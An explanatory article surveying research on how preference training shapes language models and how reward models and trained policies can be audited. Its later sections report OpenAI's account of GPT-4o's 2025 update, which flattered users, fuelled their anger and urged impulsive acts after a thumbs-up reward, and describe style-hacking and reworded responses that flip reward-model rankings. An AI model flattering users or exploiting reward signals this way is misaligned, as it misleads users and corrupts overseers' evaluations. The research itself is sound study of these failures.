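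The base model can also influence the trained policy twice, through the reference model and through the reward model. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model on Llama, Llama's relative preference for agency affects both. A stronger penalty for straying from the reference model keeps the policy closer to that preference, while a weaker penalty gives more influence to the reward model, which shares it.

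### From one word to a full answer

Annotators usually compare responses much longer than a bare "Freedom". Their choices probably constrain the scores least for responses unlike the ones they compared, so the base model has more influence on those scores. Token search may therefore overstate how much of an ordinary response's reward comes from pretraining.

There is some evidence that the patterns extend to longer text. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower an answer's score from one Gemma-based reward model. Their highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "authentic Love", and the lowest-scoring ones were strings of code fragments. Answers that commented on the question's subjectivity also scored well. But most of these strings are barely grammatical, and a policy that stays close to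 its reference model would almost never produce them.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. The one-word results suggest that a Llama-based reward model would give relatively higher scores to advice about opportunity, and a Gemma-based one to advice about family. Neither paper reports testing this. Researchers could do so by having both models score the same full-length advice, or by training a policy with each and comparing their recommendations.

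### Reward models that people can read

Some researchers build reward models whose scores come with a breakdown. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their design SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3's internal state halfway through its layers. They then discarded the upper layers, froze the autoencoder, and trained the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, along with one weight for each feature. The score is

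$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight. The version made from the eight-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activated them. One that it linked to harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one that it linked to ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. A person can therefore see which features raised or lowered a score, and by how much. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose while other scores barely moved, which is good evidence that the feature affects the score.

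The names are less reliable. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. An auditor who relied on the names might think the reward model was rewarding ethics when it was partly rewarding politeness. Many features have no name because they were rarely or never active in the data the team used for naming.

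Making the reward model readable doesn't seem to reduce its accuracy much. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the SARM made from the lower half of the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model that uses a whole Llama of that size. SARM did slightly worse on factuality (68.5 against 69.7) and safety (91.3 against 94.2), but better in the other four categories. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the features helped. To measure how readability itself affects accuracy, they would need to compare SARM with an ordinary reward model trained on the same half of the network and the same pairs, and their main results don't include one. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2, but they list no conventional model of similar size for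 comparison.

Another approach is to choose the names in advance. ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, has 19 "heads", each of which scores a labelled quality such as helpfulness or verbosity. A separate network sets the weight of each head for a given prompt. One forum post, which has not been peer reviewed, tested the heads separately, using a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether each head's score was above or below its median. The classifier's accuracy was between 74% and 92%, which is not very surprising, because each head calculates its score directly from that same internal state.

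The heads often predicted human preferences poorly. To pass the post's test, a head had to score the chosen response higher in at least 65% of pairs. Only one of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, though 17 and 18 passed on two other datasets. The verbosity head helps explain the difference. It scored the chosen response higher in only 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but when the author selected pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, it identified the wordier response 95% of the time. A head can accurately measure the quality it is named after and still predict choices badly if annotators were choosing for other reasons. To check a head's label, an auditor needs pairs that differ in the labelled quality and little else.

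### Where the scores contradict the annotators

A reward model's scores can also contradict the choices it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small open reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score. Other things being equal, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. Eloquence, which was not a goal of the training, still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

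In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. In their abstract, they say the 26% applies to parts of the dataset where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators, but in their results they give it as the rate for the whole dataset, the sum of the last two rows here.

| Reward model and annotator before training | After training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with annotator |
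|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last column leaves out pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, which made up 73% of the dataset.

A rate of 26% doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model failed. In the boiling-water example, 73 of 100 annotators chose response A. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score A higher and contradict the other 27 choices. Some of the contradicted choices in HH-RLHF may also be mistakes or close calls. In the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the annotator all along, GPT-4 Turbo usually sided with the reward model. Revel and colleagues also read the pairs and often found the two responses indistinguishable. Still, two models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't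 prove the annotators wrong. The study also covers only one reward model, with 435 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

### When rewording reverses the ranking

Rewording a response shouldn't change its rank if the meaning stays the same. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a sample of their pairs in a different tone, and the reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for worse cases in pairs that four reward models originally ranked correctly. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the words that most influenced the scores until the ranking reversed.

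In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The better response suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead of alcohol, and the worse one says it's glad the user enjoys drinking. After rewording, each response still gives the same advice, but the worse one now scores higher. The healthier advice therefore can't fully explain why the better response originally ranked higher, since the reworded version offers it too. GPT-4o kept rewriting until the ranking reversed, so these cases don't show how often ordinary rewording would reverse a ranking.

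The paper attributes the reversals to "unstable features", which help the reward model predict choices but change sharply when the wording does. A sparse autoencoder made these features easier to detect. On HH-RLHF, a classifier that used the autoencoder's features told reworded pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% when it used the raw internal state.

Correcting the scores was harder, and its success depended on what had caused the reversal. In another test, the researchers added a sentence calling the worse response helpful and safe, and a warning that the better one might be harmful or misleading. A correction trained on the autoencoder's features restored the original ranking in 81% to 100% of these HH-RLHF pairs, although such a warning may change a response's meaning. For reworded pairs, the better of the paper's two methods restored the ranking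 in 30% to 65% of cases, depending on the reward model.

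## Where do the preferences sit in the trained model's parameters?

People who use a chatbot talk to the policy, not the reward model, so whatever the policy learned from feedback must be somewhere in its own parameters. The evidence mostly supports the view that preference training makes a great many tiny changes throughout the network, rather than a small change in a particular place, such as a few neurons or a single layer. A small, local change would be much easier to audit, because a person can study a few neurons and switch them off to see what happens. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small open models, since researchers need to compare the parameters or internal states from before and after training.

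### A capability that training bypassed

An early study looked at how DPO stops a model from producing toxic text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and was already old by then. Each of its 24 layers includes a block of 4,096 neurons that read the model's internal state and add something to it. If $x$ is the internal state, the block adds

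$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines the states that activate it, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the state in proportion to its activation $m_i$. The function $f$ lets large positive inputs through and shrinks negative ones to almost nothing. Adding a value vector makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

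To find the neurons behind toxic text, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They trained it on about 560,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, and it correctly classified 94% of comments outside the training set. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. One of them promotes swear words, and another promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the swearing vector from the model's internal state cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

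Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs, which they made without annotators. For each pair, GPT-2 continued a sentence from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once while the probe steered it towards toxicity, and the team labelled the normal continuation as chosen. Training changed the model's continuation of "Holy" from a swear word to "cow" and reduced its toxicity score to 0.208.

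The toxic neurons had barely changed. Their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means an identical direction. Many small changes in earlier layers had moved the internal state away from these neurons' keys, so the neurons activated less. Multiplying seven of the toxic key vectors by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about its level before training. The model could still produce toxic text, and training had only taught it to bypass the neurons that promote it.

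### Half of all the neurons

The toxic neurons became less active after training, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement they caused. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured this with activation patching in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs. Then, in the original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained DPO's effect, the patched model should have been about as toxic as the trained one.

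| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons patched | Four wider groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

(GPT-2's scores differ from those in the earlier study partly because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.)

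The 256 neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium but only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons added less to the toxic direction after training, and the others added more.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away from it. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's result in two models and beat it in the other two, probably because the patch left out the neurons that training had pushed the wrong way. In Llama, the four groups contain about 239,000 neurons, just over half of the total.

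The team also reproduced the effect without using activations from a DPO-trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped slightly less with the original text. Small changes in many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity.

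These results are compatible with the earlier experiment, which showed that someone could undo the training by multiplying seven key vectors by ten. Patching instead showed where most of the training's effect came from. An auditor who searched only for neurons that bring toxicity back would find a few that explain little of the reduction in toxicity.

Toxicity is also an unusually simple case, because the researchers built every pair to differ only in toxicity, while annotators' choices reflect many qualities. Even toxicity may be too complex to represent with a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so they no longer fitted into the four groups.

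### Few parameters, but in almost every matrix

Counting changed parameters seems at first to favour the localised view. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO and DPO. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters changed noticeably. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with 70% to 95% of the weights unchanged, compared with only about 5% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

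But the changes were spread across the model's matrices, the grids of parameters that transform its internal state. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly every matrix had a similarly small share of changed entries. The updates were also nearly full-rank, meaning that they could alter each matrix's output in almost as many independent directions as possible. An update can do this even if it changes few entries. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, for example, changing only the 1,000 entries on the diagonal alters 0.1% of the numbers but can affect the output in all 1,000 directions.

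Many adapters used in experiments allow only low-rank updates. A preference that a model learns through such an adapter may be spread through the network differently from one it learns through ordinary training.

The changed parameters also overlapped more than chance would predict between training runs that used different data, algorithms or random starting points. Something other than the feedback therefore partly determines which parameters change. A map of the changed parameters would show an auditor where training had acted, but two datasets that taught different preferences could produce similar maps.

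### The case for a single layer

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes the clearest claim that preferences are localised. The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 80 preference pairs from Anthropic. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the chosen response was than the rejected one under the base model, then replaced the base model's internal state at one layer with the tuned model's and measured again.

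Patching in the tuned model's internal state increased the preference for chosen responses most in the middle layers. A regression of the size of this gain on the differences between the two models' internal states gave a non-zero weight to only layer 8 of the 16 layers. At layer 9, patching in only four directions of the tuned model's internal state reproduced almost the full effect.

This is weak evidence about preference training. The paper's method section says that Meta made the tuned model by supervised fine-tuning, while a figure caption labels it DPO. Either way, the comparison covers everything Meta did to turn one version into the other, so it can't isolate the effect of preferences. It also covers only one small model and 80 pairs. The weight for layer 8 is negative, so pairs with a larger difference between the models at that layer tended to show a smaller gain, which is odd if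 the layer carries the preference. The paper's text also says that the four directions hold about 15% of the variance, but a table gives a variance ratio of 0.986.

Even a stronger version of this experiment wouldn't show that training had changed layer 8 itself. The internal state at that layer contains the results of all the layers before it, so small changes throughout the first half of the network could produce a large effect there. A preference can be spread across the parameters and still be easiest to detect or transplant at one point in the computation.

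### Preferences as named features

An auditor who knows which layer or neurons matter still doesn't know what they respond to. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, addressed this by training a model to learn preferences through features that already had descriptions. They froze the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and attached a sparse autoencoder to one layer of each. They then trained an adapter that uses the internal state at that layer to strengthen, weaken or leave alone each feature, token by token. Because the adapter can only act through these features, researchers can list what it changed.

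The team trained it with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that has no reference model and so no penalty for straying from one. The loss falls as the model more clearly favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The prompts and responses came from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the labels came from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads, not from people.

A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concerned formatting such as punctuation and lists. The team then blocked the adapter's changes to each category in turn.

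| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter can't change alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter can't change style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter can't change either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, the loss rose by 2.54 when the adapter could no longer control style features, compared with 0.05 for alignment features. Per feature, style had about 37 times the effect of alignment in the smaller model and 5.5 times in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues call this style-hacking, because the adapter lowers the loss more by changing how a response looks than by changing what it says.

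The alignment category covers more than honesty, so the experiment doesn't compare style with honesty alone. The two categories also don't explain everything the adapter learned. In the 9B model, 55% of the improvement remained when the adapter could change neither. The features were sorted imperfectly, and agreement with people's sorting ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team reports that style still mattered more than alignment under worst-case assumptions about these errors.

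More seriously, the trained models became almost useless. The 9B model's score on a test of school maths problems fell from 76% to zero, while a version that other researchers had given ordinary SimPO training scored 78%. The model with the adapter also won only 0.2% of comparisons on a benchmark of general instructions, down from 35%. Retraining the adapter without access to style features raised these scores to 19% and 5.6%, so style features had caused some of the damage. But ordinary training preserved the model's maths ability and the adapter did not, so the two probably learned different things, and the adapter's features may be a poor guide to what ordinary training changes.

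Models often lose some quality when researchers steer them strongly towards a concept. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found that stronger steering made text from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B less coherent and less relevant to the task. This happened whether they changed the weights directly, used an adapter or added a vector to the internal state.

### What the model learned and what it was meant to learn

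When researchers know exactly what the feedback rewarded, they can check whether the model learned it. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They trained small models to write positive film reviews, using a reward that added up human ratings of individual words. The ratings came from a published list of words rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), so the intended value of every word was known.

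The team then built a probe to estimate the value each model had learned for a word. They took sentences such as "That movie was great" and swapped in a neutral or negative word. They used the distance between the model's internal states for the different versions to estimate how positively or negatively the model treated each word, and trained the probe to predict this estimate from a sparse autoencoder's output. In GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, the probe's value for "precious" was −0.81, although its rating in the list is 2.7. The probe's value for "great" was 1.0, compared with 3.1 in the list.

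The probes' ranking of words barely matched the list's. The rank correlations in three models were between 0.02 and 0.09, where 1 would be perfect, and only the highest was statistically distinguishable from zero. The probes were better at getting the sign right, which they did for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones.

It is hard to tell whether the error on "precious" came from the model or the probe. The estimates were more accurate for words the trained model used often, possibly because it had learned little about words that rarely earned a reward. A probe might also work better on common words.

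In a second test, on DPO-trained models of up to two billion parameters, probes separated texts that the feedback favoured from those it disfavoured with at least 99.8% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because the texts differed in how harmful or toxic they were, and a language model can probably tell an insult from a polite reply before any preference training. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the features work together to produce the behaviour.

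### Working backwards from behaviour

An outsider without access to a model's internal state can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the model's behaviour. Calculating an implicit reward requires the probabilities that two models assign to a response, but inverse reinforcement learning can work from the responses themselves.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a reward from the responses of models that they had trained to avoid toxic text. For each prompt, they paired a response from before training with one from after, and treated the later response as preferred. They then fitted the reward to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of numerical features of the text.

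Several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the original model's responses contain both a swear word and an insult, and the trained model's contain neither. The table gives three rewards that could explain the change.

| Reward | Points for a swear word | Points for an insult | Chance that the trained model's response wins | Chance that friendly swearing beats a clean insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
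| A | −2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| B | 0 | −2 | 88% | 88% |
| C | −1 | −1 | 88% | 50% |

All three score the trained model's response two points higher, so they predict the same 88%. The auditor could never tell them apart by collecting more pairs of this kind, and would need pairs in which one response swears in a friendly way and the other insults someone politely. The size of the reward is also ambiguous, because the formula for the trained policy divides the reward by $\beta$. A gap of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.5 therefore produces the same behaviour as a gap of 2 with $\beta$ at 1.

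Bou and colleagues deal with this by estimating a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They gave their method the pairs in five rounds, and the range narrowed each time. They also retrained the original model on the average of the plausible rewards. With the reward from the first round, the new model avoided toxic words partly by repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote more fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward.

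They could make that last comparison because they had chosen the true reward, a toxicity classifier. An auditor of a commercial model usually wouldn't have a true reward to compare with. The models were also small, with 70 million to one billion parameters.

The range can narrow while the ambiguity remains, because the method keeps a separate margin of uncertainty for each feature and ignores how the features vary together. In the example, the pairs determine only the sum of the two penalties, which is about −2. The margin for each penalty would still keep shrinking, and the method would settle on reward C if its starting estimates favoured neither feature. Training a new model wouldn't expose the mistake if swearing and insults also occurred together in the test prompts.

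### Finding the place and giving the reason

If researchers found the exact parameters behind the one-line reply about cooking beans, and restoring their old values brought back a full paragraph, others could repeat the test. But a list of 40,000 changed parameters, like a complete copy of the weights, isn't a reason a person can understand. It doesn't show whether the model is responding to the topic, the length of the question or something else, so it's little help in predicting how the model would answer a different question.

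In the toxicity studies, the researchers could interpret the neurons because they had chosen the preference in advance. They built the pairs around toxicity and trained a probe to detect it, so the neurons showed how the model carried out a preference they already knew. When the preferences come from annotators' choices, nobody knows beforehand which qualities to build a probe for.

Ferrao and colleagues' adapter comes closer to providing a reason, because its changes have descriptions and researchers can remove a category of features to test whether that category mattered. If the descriptions were accurate and the adapter behaved like an ordinarily trained model, "the model prefers this response because of its formatting" could be an auditable reason. It would still describe only what the policy responds to, not which labels led it to respond to formatting.

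## Can a behaviour be traced back to the feedback that caused it?

Retraining a model to test every suspicion about its feedback would be far too expensive, so developers first look for clues in their training records, and researchers use formulas to estimate what retraining would show. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a search through the training records of a commercial model.

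### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

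The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. For one option, Nerdy, the developer used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses had about 78 times as many goblin mentions, on average, as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

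The prompt explains some of this, but mentions of goblins were also becoming more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task without either word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the responses with either word.

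OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

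OpenAI also describes a loop that could have reinforced the habit. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often as training continues. Developers then reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model trained on them more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

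OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid the subject.

### Measurements and inferences

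| Step in the explanation | What OpenAI measured | What it had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy responses contained most of the goblins | 2.5% of responses, 66.7% of mentions | How much came from the prompt, the training or the users' own topics |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | That this preference was strong enough to change the model |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | Nearly equal proportional rises with and without the prompt | That the Nerdy reward caused both rises |
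| Reused responses reinforced the habit | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | How much those examples added |

The evidence about the reward is the strongest. Because OpenAI compared responses to the same task, the result can't be due to Nerdy users asking more questions about fantasy games. However, OpenAI reports that the reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets, but not by how much. The evidence for the spread is weaker. Both rates would have risen together if the Nerdy reward had made the model mention goblins more often everywhere, but also if any other change in training had done so. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

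An experiment on small open models gives some reason to doubt that the effect of a reward confined to Nerdy would have spread far by itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models to mention goblins in answers on many subjects, always with the same system prompt, then tested them with others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the model Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. After training with a persona called Playful Mentor, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed with the persona. But the models learned the habit from supervised examples, and reinforcement learning on a much larger model may work differently.

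They also found that earlier training affects how far a new habit spreads. When they first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then taught it sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) under other prompts, the average gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. This makes OpenAI's loop more plausible if the company reused Nerdy responses without the Nerdy prompt, which it doesn't specify. It also means an auditor can't always find an example that taught the behaviour directly. The Nerdy reward never applied to an ordinary conversation, so if the habit did transfer, the model generalised from responses it had written as a nerdy mentor.

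OpenAI's explanation also stops at the reward and doesn't cover why the reward favoured goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model judged the responses, so outsiders can't settle the question. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), users had noticed the goblins, and then the instruction in Codex, before OpenAI explained them. But only OpenAI could run this audit, because no one else had the reward scores, the responses from training and the fine-tuning data. Users could have asked the model why it liked goblins, but they would have needed the same records to check its answer.

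### Several causes at once

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious problem and found no single cause. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

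OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is more specific. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new reward.

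A simplified example shows why such a failure is hard to attribute. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and two changes to training each shift the balance by 0.6 points towards flattery.

| Training | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.0 |
| With the first change | 0.4 |
| With the second change | 0.4 |
| With both changes | −0.2 |

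The model flatters only when both changes are present. A developer who tests each change separately will find that the model still favours honesty. Once the failure has appeared, removing either change will fix it, so a developer who tries only one removal could easily blame that change for everything. There is no single correct way to divide the responsibility between the two changes.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would be likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because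 of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Estimating the effect of one preference pair

Both investigations identified rewards, but not the individual judgements behind them. Researchers use influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, to trace a reward model's behaviour to particular preference pairs. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more.

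Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models. They start with a validation set, a separate group of preference pairs that represents the judgements they want the reward model to make. The influence of a training pair $d$ is

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla \ell(d)$, is the gradient of the pair's loss, which has one number for each parameter showing how strongly the pair pushes on it. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and therefore how firmly the other pairs hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the push into a movement of the parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ converts that movement into a change in the validation loss. A positive result means that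 giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the validation choices.

The boiling-water example can be checked by hand because its reward model learns only the gap between the two scores. At the fitted gap of about 1, each of the 27 pairs favouring B contributes 0.73 to the gradient of the loss, and the curvature of the loss is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 19.7. Deleting one of these pairs should therefore widen the gap by 0.73 / 19.7, or 0.037. Refitting the model to 73 choices of A and 26 of B widens it by 0.038.

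The estimate is less accurate for groups of pairs. If an auditor deletes 20 of the 27 pairs favouring B, adding up the influences predicts that the gap will widen by 0.74, but refitting widens it by 1.35. If the auditor deletes all 27, the predicted widening is 1.0, but refitting gives no finite answer, because with no choices of B left in the data, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

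Real reward models also have far too many parameters for the exact calculation. Min and colleagues trained only an adapter on Llama 3 8B, but even that has 42 million parameters, and its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They therefore used DataInf, an approximation that treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each training pair. It inverts each matrix and averages the results, which is much easier than inverting the average but doesn't give quite the same answer. They also compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, after which they could calculate every pair's influence in about 92 seconds. The error may grow with the size of the model, and nobody can measure it directly on a large one, because that would require the exact calculation.

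### Finding bad labels

To test the method, Min and colleagues planted biased labels in a set of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won, and in another they reversed 4.17% so that the more sycophantic response won. The validation sets contained pairs whose chosen responses were helpful and either concise or free of sycophancy. When a planted pair and an ordinary pair are picked at random, the planted one has the more harmful influence score 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would achieve 50%, and several simpler statistical methods achieved about 60%.

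To find errors in the original labels, people then reread the 100 pairs that the method rated most harmful to the preference for concise answers, along with 100 random pairs. They judged 47 of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of the random ones. Of the other flagged pairs, 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties. The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check, but deleting everything it flags would also remove many good ones.

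These results depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues took one from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the figure for detecting planted labels fell to 62%. The validation set also determines what counts as harm. A pair in which a long answer was preferred to a short one may look harmful when measured against a validation set of concise answers, but helpful against one of detailed answers. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), on data attribution for PPO, also scores an example by its effect on a chosen validation set, though there a positive score means the example helps. A developer who says that certain annotators' labels "harmed" the model therefore has to explain who chose the validation set and why their judgement should prevail.

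Even with a fixed validation set, two reasonable methods can produce different lists. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) compared influence functions with gradient similarity, a simpler method that ignores the Hessian. The study used a one-billion-parameter model and about 8,500 pairs of summaries, and retrained the reward model after each deletion. Removing the 10% of pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity was better at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% on its list reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. The two methods largely agreed about the worst pairs, but their agreement about the best pairs was close to chance.

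### Better ethics scores and more stereotypes

In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (ICLR 2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used influence functions to study side effects of preference training. They trained four models, with 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model first imitated the chosen responses through supervised fine-tuning, then learned from the pairs through PPO or DPO. The table gives the average changes relative to the untrained models.

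| Test | Change |
|---|---|
| Recognising morally wrong actions | 31% better |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more often |
| Choosing true answers | 25% less often |
| Revealing private information | 12% more often |
| Toxicity | Negligible |

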